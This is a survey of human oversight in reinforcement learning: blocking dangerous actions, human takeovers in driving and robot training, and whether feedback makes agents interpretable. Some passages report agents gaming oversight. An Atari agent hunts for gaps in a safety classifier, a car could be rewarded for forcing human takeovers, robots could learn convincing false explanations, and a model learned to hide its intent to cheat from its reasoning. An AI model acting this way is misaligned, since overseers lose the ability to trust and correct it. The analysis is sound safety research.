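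In driving simulators, agents can make many mistakes while learning, even under a reasonable reward. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, trained an ordinary agent on a racing game's score, with 10 points for each new patch of track and −1 for leaving the road. The agent learned to drive very well, but spent about 50,000 steps on the grass during training. Some of those steps may have been worth the small penalty, so crashes are a clearer example of mistakes. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, report that three standard algorithms crashed an average of 1,740 to 24,340 times during a million steps in heavy simulated traffic. Three others also received a separate cost for crashes, as in the constrained formulation of safety,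 and still crashed between 1,840 and 11,640 times. An algorithm must be able to estimate the expected cost before it can keep that cost under a limit, and these agents had to learn the estimate from their own crashes.

*Trial without Error* considers several sources of foresight other than people. An agent can practise in a simulator, but simulating people accurately is infeasible for many tasks, and safety matters most in tasks that involve people. It can begin by imitating a careful person, but later trial and error may bring back dangerous behaviour. Or it can learn a model of how the world works and use it to predict dangers it has never encountered, much as chemists avoid some substances that nobody has ever been exposed to. So only an agent with no such model and no relevant prior knowledge must cause a harm to learn about it.

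### Removing dangerous actions

The simplest way for a person to use her foresight is *action pruning*, which means blocking actions she expects to be dangerous, such as stepping into a lava pit in Abel and colleagues' example. She could easily block too much, and an agent that is never allowed to pick up a glass will never learn to clear a table. Abel and colleagues prove that a person with good enough judgement can avoid this by following a simple rule.

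Let Q\*(s, a) be the true value of action a in state s, meaning the average return if the agent takes that action and then acts as well as possible. The person has an estimate, Q_H(s, a), that is within β of Q\*(s, a) for every action in every state. She blocks every action whose estimate is more than 2β below her highest estimate for that state.

This rule never blocks the best action. Call the truly best action a\* and the action she rates highest b. Leaving out the state, which is the same throughout:

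Q_H(a\*) ≥ Q\*(a\*) − β ≥ Q\*(b) − β ≥ Q_H(b) − 2β

She may underrate a\* by β and overrate b by β, but a\* is truly at least as good as b, so its estimate can't fall more than 2β behind. A similar chain limits how bad an allowed action a can be:

Q\*(a) ≥ Q_H(a) − β ≥ Q_H(b) − 3β ≥ Q_H(a\*) − 3β ≥ Q\*(a\*) − 4β

Suppose β is 5 and the robot has to move a glass:

| Action | True value | Her estimate | Allowed? |
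|---|---|---|---|
| Carry it upright | 50 | 45 | Yes |
| Slide it along the table | 30 | 35 | Yes |
| Balance it on a stack of plates | 28 | 33 | No |
| Throw it | −100 | −95 | No |

Her highest estimate is 45, so she allows any action she rates at 35 or more. Sliding the glass just qualifies, although its true value is 20 lower than that of carrying it, the maximum gap of 4β. If the robot also had a tray, worth 49, and she overrated it at 54, the cutoff would rise to 44. Carrying the glass, which she rates at 45, would still pass.

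The guarantee weakens as β grows, and β must be at least as large as her worst mistake about any action in any state. Suppose she thinks a bottle of bleach contains water, and therefore overrates pouring it into the soup by 1,000. Then β is at least 1,000, and the rule can guarantee only that an allowed action is no more than 4,000 worse than the best, however well she judges actions involving glasses.

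Abel and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the agent's whole policy is never worth more than 4β less than the best policy. Their proof doesn't establish this, because it bounds the loss from one bad action followed by perfect behaviour, and an agent can make an allowed mistake at every step. Suppose a robot earns 20 for each step it works and 0 for each step it idles, with a discount factor of 0.9. Working forever is worth 20/(1 − 0.9) = 200. Idling once and then working forever is worth 0.9 × 200 = 180, which is 20 less. If the person estimates these values at 195 and 185, her errors are no larger than β = 5 and she allows both actions. But a robot that idles forever earns 0, which is 200 less than the best policy, while the claimed limit is 4β = 20.

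In general, the losses can add up to 4β/(1 − γ), which is 2,000 in this example if the discount factor is 0.99. Pruning can therefore rule out single disasters worse than 4β, but not a long series of small harms, such as the small scratches a robot leaves on the floor on every trip.

Abel and colleagues tested the blocking in Catcher, a simple game in which a paddle catches falling objects, after adding a large penalty for moving the paddle too fast. After 400,000 actions, the agent without blocking was performing almost as well as the agent with it, but its total return was around five times worse. A program did the blocking, so the test did not show whether a person could do it, or for how long.

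### Four and a half hours of Atari

*Trial without Error*, from 2017, reports the first serious attempt to find out whether human oversight can keep an agent safe while it learns. The researchers used three Atari games, in which an agent's death normally does no harm, and declared certain events catastrophic. The agent had to avoid moving its paddle near the bottom of the screen in *Pong*, shooting its own defensive barriers in *Space Invaders*, and losing a life on the first level of *Road Runner*.

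One of the researchers watched a slowed-down game frame by frame for about four and a half hours, replacing catastrophic actions with safe ones and penalizing the agent for each attempt. The team then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the researcher's decisions, and set it to block some safe actions rather than miss dangerous ones. The Blocker took over for another 12 to 24 hours of play at full speed.

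Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When the person and then the Blocker oversaw them, the agents in *Pong* and *Space Invaders* caused none and still learned to play well. The *Pong* Blocker also stopped an agent that the researchers had trained to seek out the forbidden zone.

The Blocker worked less well in *Road Runner*. Agents in this game can learn to die on purpose at a precise moment, because they then repeat part of the first level, where they earn more points than on the second. The first version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. The Blocker probably failed to recognise the danger because the corner looked so different from the rest of the game. By exploring at random, the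 agent was in effect searching for the Blocker's mistakes, and it earned points when it found one.

The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the human labels and retrained the Blocker. Deaths fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, compared with 0.005 for an agent with no oversight. The agent still died about 100 times per million frames, but the improvement suggests that much of the original failure came from the person's labeling mistakes and not from the classifier.

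The experiment also tested whether a large enough penalty could replace blocking. In *Pong* and *Road Runner*, the penalty for a catastrophe was larger than anything the agent could earn in a game, so causing one was never worthwhile. The agents that received the penalty without blocking improved a lot, but never stopped causing catastrophes. In *Pong*, the researchers traced this to forgetting. Once an agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it had few new examples of what happened there, and as its network changed, the probability of a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. The agent had to repeat the mistake to relearn the penalty. A correct reward can therefore fail to keep an agent safe even after the agent has learned from it.

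The cost in human time is harder to accept. The paper gives a simple formula:

total time = time per decision × observations per attempted catastrophe × catastrophes needed to train the Blocker

For *Pong*, this comes to 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little under four and a half hours. A new agent tried to enter the forbidden zone often, about once every 166 observations. Once it had learned to stay away, it tried only about once every 100,000. Starting with an agent that cautious would have raised the total to about 110 days. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, the researchers estimated at least a year.

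These figures are now mostly of historical interest, because the *Pong* Blocker was a tiny network and a modern one that already recognised objects would probably need far fewer examples. Even with a better classifier, though, a careful agent gives a person few chances to show what is dangerous, and a careless one needs constant supervision.

### Taking the wheel

If a person can only block actions, the agent has to find a better one by itself. In many later methods, the person takes over the controls and shows the agent what to do. In Peng and colleagues' method, *proxy value propagation*, a person watches a simulated car and presses a button to take over whenever she dislikes what it is doing. The method uses no reward function. It gives her action a value of +1 and the action the car was about to take a value of −1, and trains the car to prefer actions with high values.

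Ordinary reinforcement learning updates then spread these values to moments when nobody intervened. With a discount factor of 0.9, an action that leads to a state whose best action is worth 1 gets a value of 0.9, and the action before it gets 0.81. Without this step, the success rate in the main driving test fell from 86% to 22%.

A seemingly simpler scheme, which treats the human's takeover as a reward of 1 and the car's rejected action as a reward of −1, can reward the car for driving badly. The car never carries out the rejected action, so the algorithm can't observe what would have followed it. That leaves only the rewards of 1, which the car receives whenever the human is driving, so it can earn more by forcing her to take over. In a preliminary experiment with such rewards, the car learned nothing useful however much people helped.

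The researchers compared their method with algorithms that learned from the simulator's own reward:

| Driver | Training steps | Crashes in training | Crashes per 1,000 steps | Drives completed in testing | Crashes per test drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, no person | 1,000,000 | 1,740 | 1.7 | 70% | 0.47 |
| SAC, no person | 1,000,000 | 2,760 | 2.8 | 82% | 0.73 |
| Proxy value propagation | 40,000 | 77 | 1.9 | 86% | 0.90 |

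The car with a human supervisor crashed 77 times during training, compared with 1,740 times for TD3, the safest of the standard algorithms. It crashed less because it needed 25 times fewer steps. Per step, it crashed about as often as TD3, even though a person was driving 37% of the time. This comparison slightly favors TD3, because its average includes hundreds of thousands of steps after it had learned the basics. A person driving without any agent also crashed 39 times in 30,000 steps, or 1.3 times per 1,000 steps.

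In testing, the car trained under human supervision drove alone. It completed more journeys than the others but crashed nearly twice as often per drive as TD3. Human intervention greatly reduced the number of crashes during training, in line with the safety argument, but it did not make the car safer once trained.

In CARLA, another driving simulator, cars learned within just 30 minutes to complete 73% of their routes. People found it tiring and difficult to supervise cars that acted partly at random, since a car might suddenly swerve towards the roadside. The researchers therefore removed the randomness. They assume that the person stays attentive throughout and always demonstrates good driving, and they acknowledge that poor demonstrations damage learning. All the crashes were virtual, and repeating the experiment in real traffic would be risky.

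### Correcting real robots

Most of the evidence from outside simulators comes from robot arms. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe a system called HIL-SERL in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. The robot starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations and then practises, while an operator with a hand-held controller takes over when it needs help. It learns from both its own attempts and the operator's corrections. Its reward is 1 when a classifier classifies the task as complete and 0 otherwise.

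After one to two and a half hours of training, the robots assembled a timing belt and parts of a computer, flipped objects in a pan, and whipped a single block out of a wooden tower. Luo and colleagues report near-perfect success on almost all the tasks. On average, the robots succeeded about twice as often as robots that only imitated the same amount of human data.

These corrections were mainly meant to help the robot learn. Luo and colleagues credit safety during training to a low-level controller, which limited what the arm could do when it touched things, whatever the learning algorithm commanded. This makes sense for fast contact, where a controller can react long before a person notices anything. But because the controller was also preventing harm, we can't use the robots' safety record to judge how much harm the operator prevented.

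*BEE*, published in September 2026, starts from a more capable robot. A large pretrained model turns camera images and an instruction into proposed movements, and reinforcement learning adjusts the proposals. The operator takes over when the robot is about to fail and can't recover by itself. The system learns to predict how she would correct each proposal and how much her corrections vary in each direction of movement. It then limits how far the policy may stray from the predicted correction:

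average over directions of (distance from predicted correction)² / (predicted variance) ≤ limit

Suppose the policy differs from the predicted correction by 2 units at each of two joints. If the person's corrections typically vary by 1 unit at the first joint and 3 units at the second, the differences add 4 and 0.44, respectively, to a sum that is then divided by the number of directions. The robot therefore follows the corrections closely where they are consistent and can look for something better where they vary more.

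| Task | Success before training | Success after training | Share of training under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 90% | 100% | 12% |
| Hanging up a bag of snacks | 0% | 85% | 17% |
| Aligning a cloth | 37% | 90% | 65% |
| Placing a bowl (simulated) | 28% | 90% | 27% |

The success rates for the charger and cloth tasks cover only the final, delicate phase. The operator's total workload was modest, since each real task had 90 episodes of at most a minute. But she controlled the robot for nearly two-thirds of the steps in the cloth task, so the robot was hardly learning by itself there.

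*BEE* also tests HIL-SERL on two of the tasks. It never succeeded, and the operator was in control more than 90% of the time. HIL-SERL has to learn its policy from scratch and these tasks are long, so the failure doesn't contradict the near-perfect results of 2024, but it does show how much the effect of human corrections depends on what the robot can already do.

These results are thin evidence about safety. Success rates and intervention rates don't measure how often chargers break or operators get hurt, and a robot can fail a task, for example by dropping a bag of snacks, without hurting anyone. One graph for *BEE* shows a "violation rate", but this measures how often the policy exceeds the limit on straying from predicted corrections, not how often it causes harm. Robotics researchers mostly use intervention because it saves robot time, and its value for safety is still largely inferred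 from the fact that a person could have stopped the arm.

### Making the mistakes in a simulator

A person supervising a real robot can still intervene too late, so another approach lets the agent make its mistakes in a simulator learned from recordings of the real world. ReQueST, an older method described by Kazantzidis and colleagues, first learns to predict the results of actions from recordings that contain no rewards. It then generates imaginary clips that should be especially informative, asks a person to label them, updates a reward model with the labels, and repeats the process. This lets the person label a crash as bad before one happens in the real world.

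Generating good clips takes a lot of computation. In Kazantzidis and colleagues' tests, each 50-step clip took more than three minutes, so someone labelling 75 of them would have waited about four hours. Their own method, DROPJ, has the person create the clips by playing in the learned simulator, including driving off the road on purpose. Ten 30-second games were enough for the racing task. When both methods used the same kind of label, agents trained on the played clips scored higher on average, though the evidence was weak (p = 0.06).

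The person then compares pairs of these clips, and DROPJ also asks her for a reason. She first says whether each clip is safe. If both are, she says which she prefers. The answers become a label between 0 and 1:

| First clip | Second clip | Her preference | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | Not asked | 1 |
| Unsafe | Safe | Not asked | 0 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Not asked | 0.5 |
| Safe | Safe | First | 0.75 |
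| Safe | Safe | Second | 0.25 |
| Safe | Safe | Neither | 0.5 |

The reward model is trained to predict the label, which is the probability that the first clip is preferred. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, it can match a label of 0.75 by giving the first clip a total reward about 1.1 higher than the second. No finite gap matches a label of 1, so training keeps pushing the totals for safe and unsafe clips further apart. Judgements about safety therefore affect the reward much more than preferences for speed, whose effect is limited.

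Kazantzidis and colleagues present this as a theorem that the reward model will prioritise safety. Their proof shows that safety labels affect the model more where its predictions are uncertain, which is a good reason to expect safer behaviour but doesn't guarantee it. The agent still adds up predicted rewards over a planned drive, so enough fast driving could outweigh a moment on the grass. The third row of the table is also a weakness, because a pair of clips showing one wheel on the kerb and the car lost in a field gets the same label as two equally good drives, so the model can't learn from it which is worse.

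The trained car plans by simulating many possible sequences of actions and picking the one with the highest predicted reward. It carries out the first few actions, then plans again. With 500 comparisons, which took about 66 minutes, cars trained with reasons spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on the same number of plain preferences. They slowed down for bends, and they covered significantly less track than cars trained on preferences that allowed ties. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest that plain preferences may be better suited to a real race, and reasons to driving in a city centre.

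In a harder version with potholes and other cars, the person also named the most serious hazard, and each hazard had its own label strength. Lowering the strengths for potholes and cars from 1 to 0.98 almost eliminated driving on the grass, but the agent hit more potholes and cars. Such a small change probably matters because a reward gap of about 3.9 can match a strength of 0.98, while no finite gap can match a strength of 1. When the researchers lowered the strength for cars alone, the agent also hit more potholes, because collisions pushed it into them.

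One person provided most of the labels. A second person relabelled the clips for the simpler task, and the car trained on her answers avoided the grass just as well. Leaving out skipped pairs, the two disagreed on 23% of the pairs in which both clips were safe, but on only 2% of the rest. The low disagreement on the rest is reassuring because the method is far more sensitive to mistakes about safety. The car's performance fell only slightly when the researchers deliberately changed 60% of the answers about safe pairs, but it collapsed when they changed more than 15% of the answers about unsafe clips.

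None of the human feedback required the car to leave the real road, but building the simulator did. The researchers recorded 600 games in the original environment, some with unsafe driving, because a simulator trained without examples of driving on grass can't predict what happens there. For real machines, they suggest using data from past failures and controlled accidents, such as a car rolling gently into foam barriers or a robot dropping plastic cups. The method therefore still needs some dangerous events, but far fewer, and they can be gentle. The "real world" in this experiment was also a video game, and even there the car drove much worse when both the grass and the road changed colour.

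### When nobody can react in time

A person in *Trial without Error* took 0.8 seconds on average to judge a frame. A car at 50 km/h covers about 11 metres in that time. Abel and colleagues point out that a fast car, unlike a slow one, can't brake at the last second, so the person has to recognise the danger well in advance. The Atari experiments avoided this problem by including only catastrophes that the agent could escape at the last moment, and by slowing the games down.

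Slowing down works for a household robot that can take ten minutes to clear a table. It also allows an arrangement that *Trial without Error* mentions only in a footnote, in which the system blocks any action that might lead to an unfamiliar situation and sends it to a person, who can decide later while the robot waits. A car on a motorway can't wait for a decision, so its protection has to come from practice in a simulator or from automatic limits like those on Luo and colleagues' robot arms.

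A more basic problem is that a person can't prevent harms she doesn't foresee, however fast she reacts. If she thinks the bleach is water, she will let the robot pour it, and she will also mark a clip of it from a learned simulator as safe. Engineers therefore still need sensors for dangers that people can miss, such as a gas leak.

An agent may still need supervision after the human stops watching. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a robot system in which a second learned agent decides when and how to correct the robot, but a person can still take over as a safety backstop. The *Pong* experiment shows why removing all supervision is risky. After receiving penalties for hundreds of thousands of frames, the agent played very well but still attempted a catastrophe about once in every hundred games, so it was safe only with the Blocker in place.

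However, when the researchers stopped the *Pong* agent from learning and made it always choose its highest-rated action, it attempted no catastrophes. A manufacturer could likewise supervise a robot in training, freeze its policy, test it thoroughly and sell it without a supervisor. A robot that keeps learning in its owner's kitchen would still need a supervisor, because it can later forget what it learned about hot pans.

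## Whether human involvement makes a system interpretable

A manufacturer who freezes a robot's policy and tests it would find the testing much easier if people could understand the policy. The idea that human involvement helps with this combines three separate claims:

- People need explanations of an agent in order to teach it well.
- People's feedback can steer training towards policies that people understand.
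- Feedback that includes reasons leaves a readable record of what the agent is supposed to pursue.

If people need explanations to teach well, then human involvement requires interpretability, and engineers have to provide it in some other way. Only the claims about steering and about reasons treat interpretability as a result of human involvement, and both face the objection that ordinary feedback is about behaviour.

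Suppose two household robots behave identically in every situation, but one follows a short decision tree and the other a large neural network. Clips of the two robots look the same, so a person comparing them has no reason to favour the robot that is easier to interpret. A reward model fitted to her choices gives both robots the same return, however many comparisons she makes. The reward model is usually a neural network too, so engineers end up with two opaque networks instead of one.

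### Explanations that help people teach

Retzlaff and colleagues want explanations in every phase of a project, and they point out that different people need different kinds. Developers want to compare versions of a model. Experts who guide the agent during training want to see its current policy and how their guidance has changed it. Testers need summaries of what the agent has learned, and end users need explanations short enough not to distract them. One common tool is the *counterfactual* explanation, which describes what the agent would have done in a different situation. For example, a forestry robot could show how it would change its path around an obstacle. Each explanation covers a single case, so people need many of them to understand a complex policy.

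This is a position paper, and its claim about teaching needs to be tested in experiments. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) reports an experiment in which a real robot arm learned to carry a mug of coffee across a table. People taught the arm by moving it by hand while trying to keep the mug upright, low, away from electronics and away from people. Few people can attend to all four aims at once.

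The method looks for aims that the demonstrator gave too little attention. If she always holds the mug upright, its tilt hardly varies between demonstrations. If the mug's distance from the laptop varies widely, she may not care about the laptop, or she may have been focusing on keeping the mug upright. The robot then displays a message that names the laptop and asks for more demonstrations.

Twelve people gave extra demonstrations under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot carry out what it had learned so far, and after a message that named the neglected aim. The message was always correct. Demonstrations given after the message improved the learned reward by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the full range of true rewards in the test set. Those given without guidance made it worse by 0.018, and those given after watching the robot made it worse by 0.016.

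Most of this small gain seems to have come from how the algorithm interpreted the demonstrations. After a message about the laptop, it used the new demonstrations mainly to learn about the laptop and the old ones for everything else. When the researchers removed this weighting, the demonstrations that followed a message also made the reward worse, by 0.017. When they applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. But the weighting is justified only if people did concentrate on the laptop, and the message gives engineers grounds to assume so, which in effect makes the person easier for the robot to interpret.

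The people who first watched the robot often misidentified the aim it had failed to learn. This supports the objection about behaviour, because they saw what a comparison shows and still misjudged what the robot had learned. They didn't seem to mind, though. Five of the twelve liked watching the robot best, five liked the message best, and the message did not significantly reduce their workload.

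A second study, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), uses comparisons instead of demonstrations. Suppose one path keeps the mug 60 cm from a person but only 10 cm from the laptop, while another keeps it 20 cm from the person and 50 cm from the laptop. Someone who chooses the second path may care more about the laptop or may not have noticed the person. If the robot first asks her to focus on the distance to people, her answer shows how she feels about that distance.

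Another twelve people answered ten such questions for each of two tasks. The robot recovered the intended reward significantly better when a message came with the questions, and people found the questions easier and less work. As before, the message was always correct, and the algorithm interpreted the answers differently when a message was present, so the explanation itself may account for only part of the improvement.

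The example with the two paths also shows why such messages stop helping. An answer about only the distance to people doesn't show how to balance people against laptops. In simulations with one neglected aim, the learned reward improved over the first few questions and then got worse, as the robot gave that aim increasing weight relative to the others. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as the uncertainty shrinks, but have not tested this.

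These experiments give some support to the claim that explanations help people teach, but they don't show that teaching produces explanations, because the researchers wrote the message and the code that determines what it names. The message also describes a gap in the robot's learned reward rather than explaining why the robot moved its arm.

Teaching a robot can still tell the teacher a little about what it has learned. In an online survey for *Here's What I've Learned* (2021), people could infer what a robot was learning from the questions it asked. If a robot stops asking about cups and asks only about wine glasses, its owner can reasonably guess that it is no longer uncertain about the cups. The paper also describes robots designed to choose questions partly for what they reveal to the person. The interaction itself therefore improves the owner's understanding of the robot's estimate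 of her wishes, though not of its policy.

### Selecting policies that people can read

People could favour a readable policy if they compared the policies themselves instead of clips, which don't show how readable a policy is. *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences* describes a method for this, PASTEL, which searches for decision trees that suit a particular user.

1. The system trains an ordinary agent and uses it to generate an initial population of decision trees.
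2. It describes each tree by a list of attributes, such as how well the tree performs and how many rules it has.
3. It sets aside any tree that another tree equals or beats on every attribute and beats on at least one. The user would nearly always reject such a tree, so asking about it would reveal little.
4. It keeps several estimates of how much the user values each attribute, and shows her the pair of trees for which her two possible answers would change those estimates in the most different directions.
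5. She picks a tree, and the system updates every estimate.
6. For each estimate, an *evolutionary algorithm* produces new trees. It recombines parts of high-scoring trees, makes random changes, and repeats this for several generations. The process then returns to step 3.

Suppose there are three trees for clearing a table, with success and brevity both scored from 0 to 1:

| Tree | Success | Brevity |
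|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.3 |

Tree C drops out because B beats it on both attributes. A tree's score is the sum of its attributes, each multiplied by its weight. If the system starts by assuming that only success matters, with weights of 1 and 0, A scores 0.95 and B scores 0.90. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives a 49% chance that the user will pick B. If she does pick it, each weight changes as follows:

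new weight = old weight + step size × (1 − predicted chance of her choice) × (value in the chosen tree − value in the rejected tree)

With a step size of 1, the weight on success falls to 0.97 and the weight on brevity rises to 0.31. Tree B now scores 1.12 and tree A 0.99, so the next generation will contain more short trees. The user can also read the two weights and object if they don't reflect what she wants.

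Ordinary reinforcement learning would have difficulty with a preference for brevity, because it improves a policy piece by piece and brevity is a property of the whole tree. A limit of 20 rules, for example, doesn't divide into smaller limits for each part of the tree.

The paper reports that in two environments, PASTEL found policies that better matched users' preferences, and asked fewer questions, than standard techniques did. However, the users were simulated, and the paper assumes that the attributes capture everything users care about in a policy. The experiments show that the search can find trees that suit a simulated user, but they did not test whether real people understood the chosen trees better than the rejected ones.

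PASTEL answers the objection about behaviour, because its users see more than behaviour. But the policies were readable because every candidate was already a decision tree before anyone gave feedback. The feedback determined which of these readable policies the agent got. This can still be useful, since one hospital may want the shortest possible tree, while another may accept a longer one that treats groups of patients more equally.

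### A robot that goes the way people asked

*Increasing Transparency of Reinforcement Learning using Shielding for Human Preferences and Explanations* (Angelopoulos, Mangiacapra and colleagues, 2023) reports the most direct experiment on people's understanding. Twenty-six people each placed obstacles and a goal on a grid, and a robot learned to reach the goal. Each person also stated a preference for its route, such as going round obstacles clockwise or keeping to the north of the map.

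A program called a *shield* checked each action the robot chose. If the action was unsafe, the shield replaced it with a random safe one. It then substituted the action the person preferred, if that action was safe and the robot's current estimates rated it at least as highly. In some conditions, the robot also gave a short explanation whenever the shield changed an action, comparing the new action with the one it replaced.

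Everyone saw four versions of the robot: one that used the preference, one that gave explanations, one that did both and one that did neither. They then rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood why the robot moved as it did, how well they understood what it would do next, and how closely its behaviour matched what they expected. The table gives the p-values for the significant differences, with a dash where the paper lists none. In each comparison, the version named first got the higher ratings.

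| Comparison | Why it moved | What it would do next | Behaved as expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, against neither | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| Both, against explanations only | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Both, against preferences only | – | – | 0.037 |
| Preferences only, against explanations only | 0.017 | – | – |
| Preferences only, against neither | – | – | – |
| Explanations only, against neither | – | – | – |

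Combining preferences with explanations did better than the plain robot on all three ratings, but neither did so alone. Angelopoulos and colleagues emphasise that preferences made the robot's movements easier to understand than explanations did. The evidence for this is weak, because it rests on one p-value of 0.017 among 18 possible comparisons. The comparison was also unfair to explanations, because people stated a preference every time, even when the robot was going to ignore it. Someone who asks for a clockwise route and watches the robot go the other way may well give it low marks, however clear its explanation is.

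People understandably find a robot easier to understand when it does what they asked. Someone who asked it to go clockwise around obstacles can predict which way it will turn at the next one without knowing anything about its policy. This is probably the most natural way for human involvement to help with interpretability, and it doesn't require a readable model. But the prediction is only as reliable as the robot is obedient, and it covers only the choices the person has expressed a view about.

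The ratings also measure how well people thought they understood the robot. The study didn't test that understanding by having people predict the robot's next move, which would have been simple to add to a game on a grid. More transparent robots also seemed safer, more comfortable and more reliable, but the later journal version, *What is behind the curtain?* (Angelopoulos, Mangiacapra and colleagues, 2025), makes clear that these were people's perceptions too.

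The people in this study weren't strictly in the learning loop either, since they stated a single preference before the robot began to learn. The shield stayed on after training because the researchers could not guarantee that the final policy would include the preferred actions. So when people found the robot easier to understand, they were judging it together with its shield.

### Reasons that disappear into a network

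A person who explains her judgement gives the agent more information than a bare choice does. *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an experiment in which trainers taught an agent to play the driving game Enduro by marking its actions as good or bad. Some trainers also marked the parts of the image that mattered. In half an hour, they gave 2,026 judgements with these visual explanations, compared with 2,405 from trainers who gave none. Explaining therefore took little extra time, and the agents trained with explanations performed significantly better, though the researchers trained each kind of agent only three times.

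These reasons improved the teaching, but they did not make the agent interpretable, because they were used to train a neural network. The same is true of DROPJ, the driving method that asks people whether each clip is safe. Anyone who keeps the trainers' original answers can read what the trainers wanted, but still has to examine the network or test the car to find out what the agent learned.

### Rewards that people can read

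A readable reward model needs a different form, and it can have one even if people give no reasons at all. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) learns a reward from ordinary comparisons and writes it as a decision tree. A small tree for a robot carrying a glass might look like this:

- If the glass is within 5 cm of the edge of the table, the reward is −3.
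- Otherwise, if the glass is upright, the reward is 1.
- Otherwise, the reward is −2.

The algorithm chooses the questions and the numbers so that the totals for each clip predict people's choices. An owner who reads the result may notice that none of the questions concern the cat, and she can say so before the robot starts optimising it. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies the idea to simulated flights. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2023) tries it on agents that work from images. It finds that the trees are often interpretable and can reveal a misaligned reward, and that agents trained on them often do about as well as agents trained on neural-network rewards.

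A readable reward also doesn't make the agent's behaviour predictable. The rewards in Hungry Thirsty were only four numbers, yet many of the experts failed to foresee what an agent would do to maximise the total. An owner who reads the reward learns the robot's goal but still has to work out how the robot will pursue it.

A recent method for chatbots goes further and has no people judging the answers. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn the principles that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models into 329 criteria, such as whether an answer overstates its certainty or gives excessively harsh feedback. Other language models score each answer on the criteria, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. Their experiments used 89 of the criteria, with initial weights set to match rankings made by AI models.

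Some criteria can't be judged from the answer alone. For example, an answer that agrees with the user may be flattery or an honest opinion. To find out which, the system removes the user's opinion from the question, generates new answers, and checks whether the content changes.

The researchers then changed individual weights and retrained three models, each time on the answers that scored highest under the new reward. When they raised the weight on conservative arguments and lowered the weight on liberal ones, the models' answers became more conservative, even on topics they had not seen in training. Penalising flattery made the models much less sensitive to users' stated opinions. Changing the political lean had little effect on harmfulness, but rewarding helpfulness also produced more harmful answers.

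This is better evidence of interpretability than people's ratings, because the researchers used the reward to predict what would happen and then checked their predictions. They could not have identified those effects from a standard reward model, which combines all the considerations behind people's choices into one number. Even so, a person can understand each of the 89 weights and still be unable to predict their combined effect.

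Comparing these methods suggests that a reward's readability depends on the form engineers choose for it. The Enduro agent remained opaque even though its trainers gave reasons, while the reward trees were readable even though the people who taught them gave none. Gaebler and colleagues obtained a readable reward from written principles and AI feedback. Human involvement is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a readable reward, although someone still has to read the reward for its readability to be useful.

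### Tracing a bad answer to the judgements behind it

Each comparison a person makes is readable, even if the network trained on those comparisons isn't. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) use the comparisons to explain why a chatbot gave a bad answer. The chatbot has learned to give answers that its reward model rates highly, so they look for the comparisons that led the reward model to rate the bad answer highly.

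A reward model turns each answer into a list of numbers, called *features*, just before its final step. The method represents a comparison by the features of the chosen answer minus those of the rejected one. It looks for a small set of nearby comparisons whose weighted average equals the features of the bad answer. Because the final step is linear, applying the same weights to the differences in reward gives the bad answer's reward. Suppose a needlessly long answer breaks down into two comparisons in which people chose the longer reply, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If the reward model scored the chosen reply higher by 2 in the first comparison and by 1 in the second, the long answer's reward is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6.

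An engineer can read the two comparisons and see what went wrong. The system then adjusts the reward model so that it no longer predicts the choices people made in those comparisons. It also retrains the chatbot on the questions it answered badly, while limiting how much its other answers can change. Liu and colleagues report that this improves on ordinary RLHF.

This method comes closest to making interpretability a result of human feedback, because its explanations consist of people's own judgements. But there may be no set of comparisons that averages exactly to the bad answer, in which case the method explains the nearest point that some set can match. It also measures nearness in the network's features, which people can't read. And the paper deals only with bad answers caused by misleading comparisons. If the cause was instead that nobody had compared answers of that kind, the method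 would still return the nearest comparisons it could find, and engineers might remove sound judgements.

### When explanations earn reward

If people can reward a short decision tree, they could also reward an agent for explaining itself clearly. This is riskier because an explanation, unlike a decision tree, is separate from the policy and may not match it. Suppose a robot moves every transparent object it sees, for no good reason. It could say truthfully that it moved a glass because the glass was transparent, or falsely that it did so because the glass was too near the edge. The false explanation sounds more sensible, so a person who can't inspect the robot's policy will probably rate it higher. Training on those ratings would then make the robot's explanations more convincing and less accurate.

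A model can learn to leave its intention to cheat out of its written reasoning, as one OpenAI model did. An automated judge doesn't prevent this, since Gaebler and colleagues note that agents can learn to exploit rewards that depend on a language model's scores.

Developers can remove the direct pressure on an agent to make its written reasoning look good by hiding that reasoning from the person or program that assigns the reward. But this also removes the direct pressure to make the reasoning clear, so people may find it harder to follow.

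Another possibility is to reward explanations for how well they help a person predict what the robot will do in new situations. The explanation about the edge would lead her to predict that the robot will leave a glass in the middle of the table alone, and the robot would lose reward when it moved the glass. This would take far more of her time than picking the better of two clips, and a false explanation could still earn full reward if none of the new situations exposed it.

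## When human judgement is wrong or can be gamed

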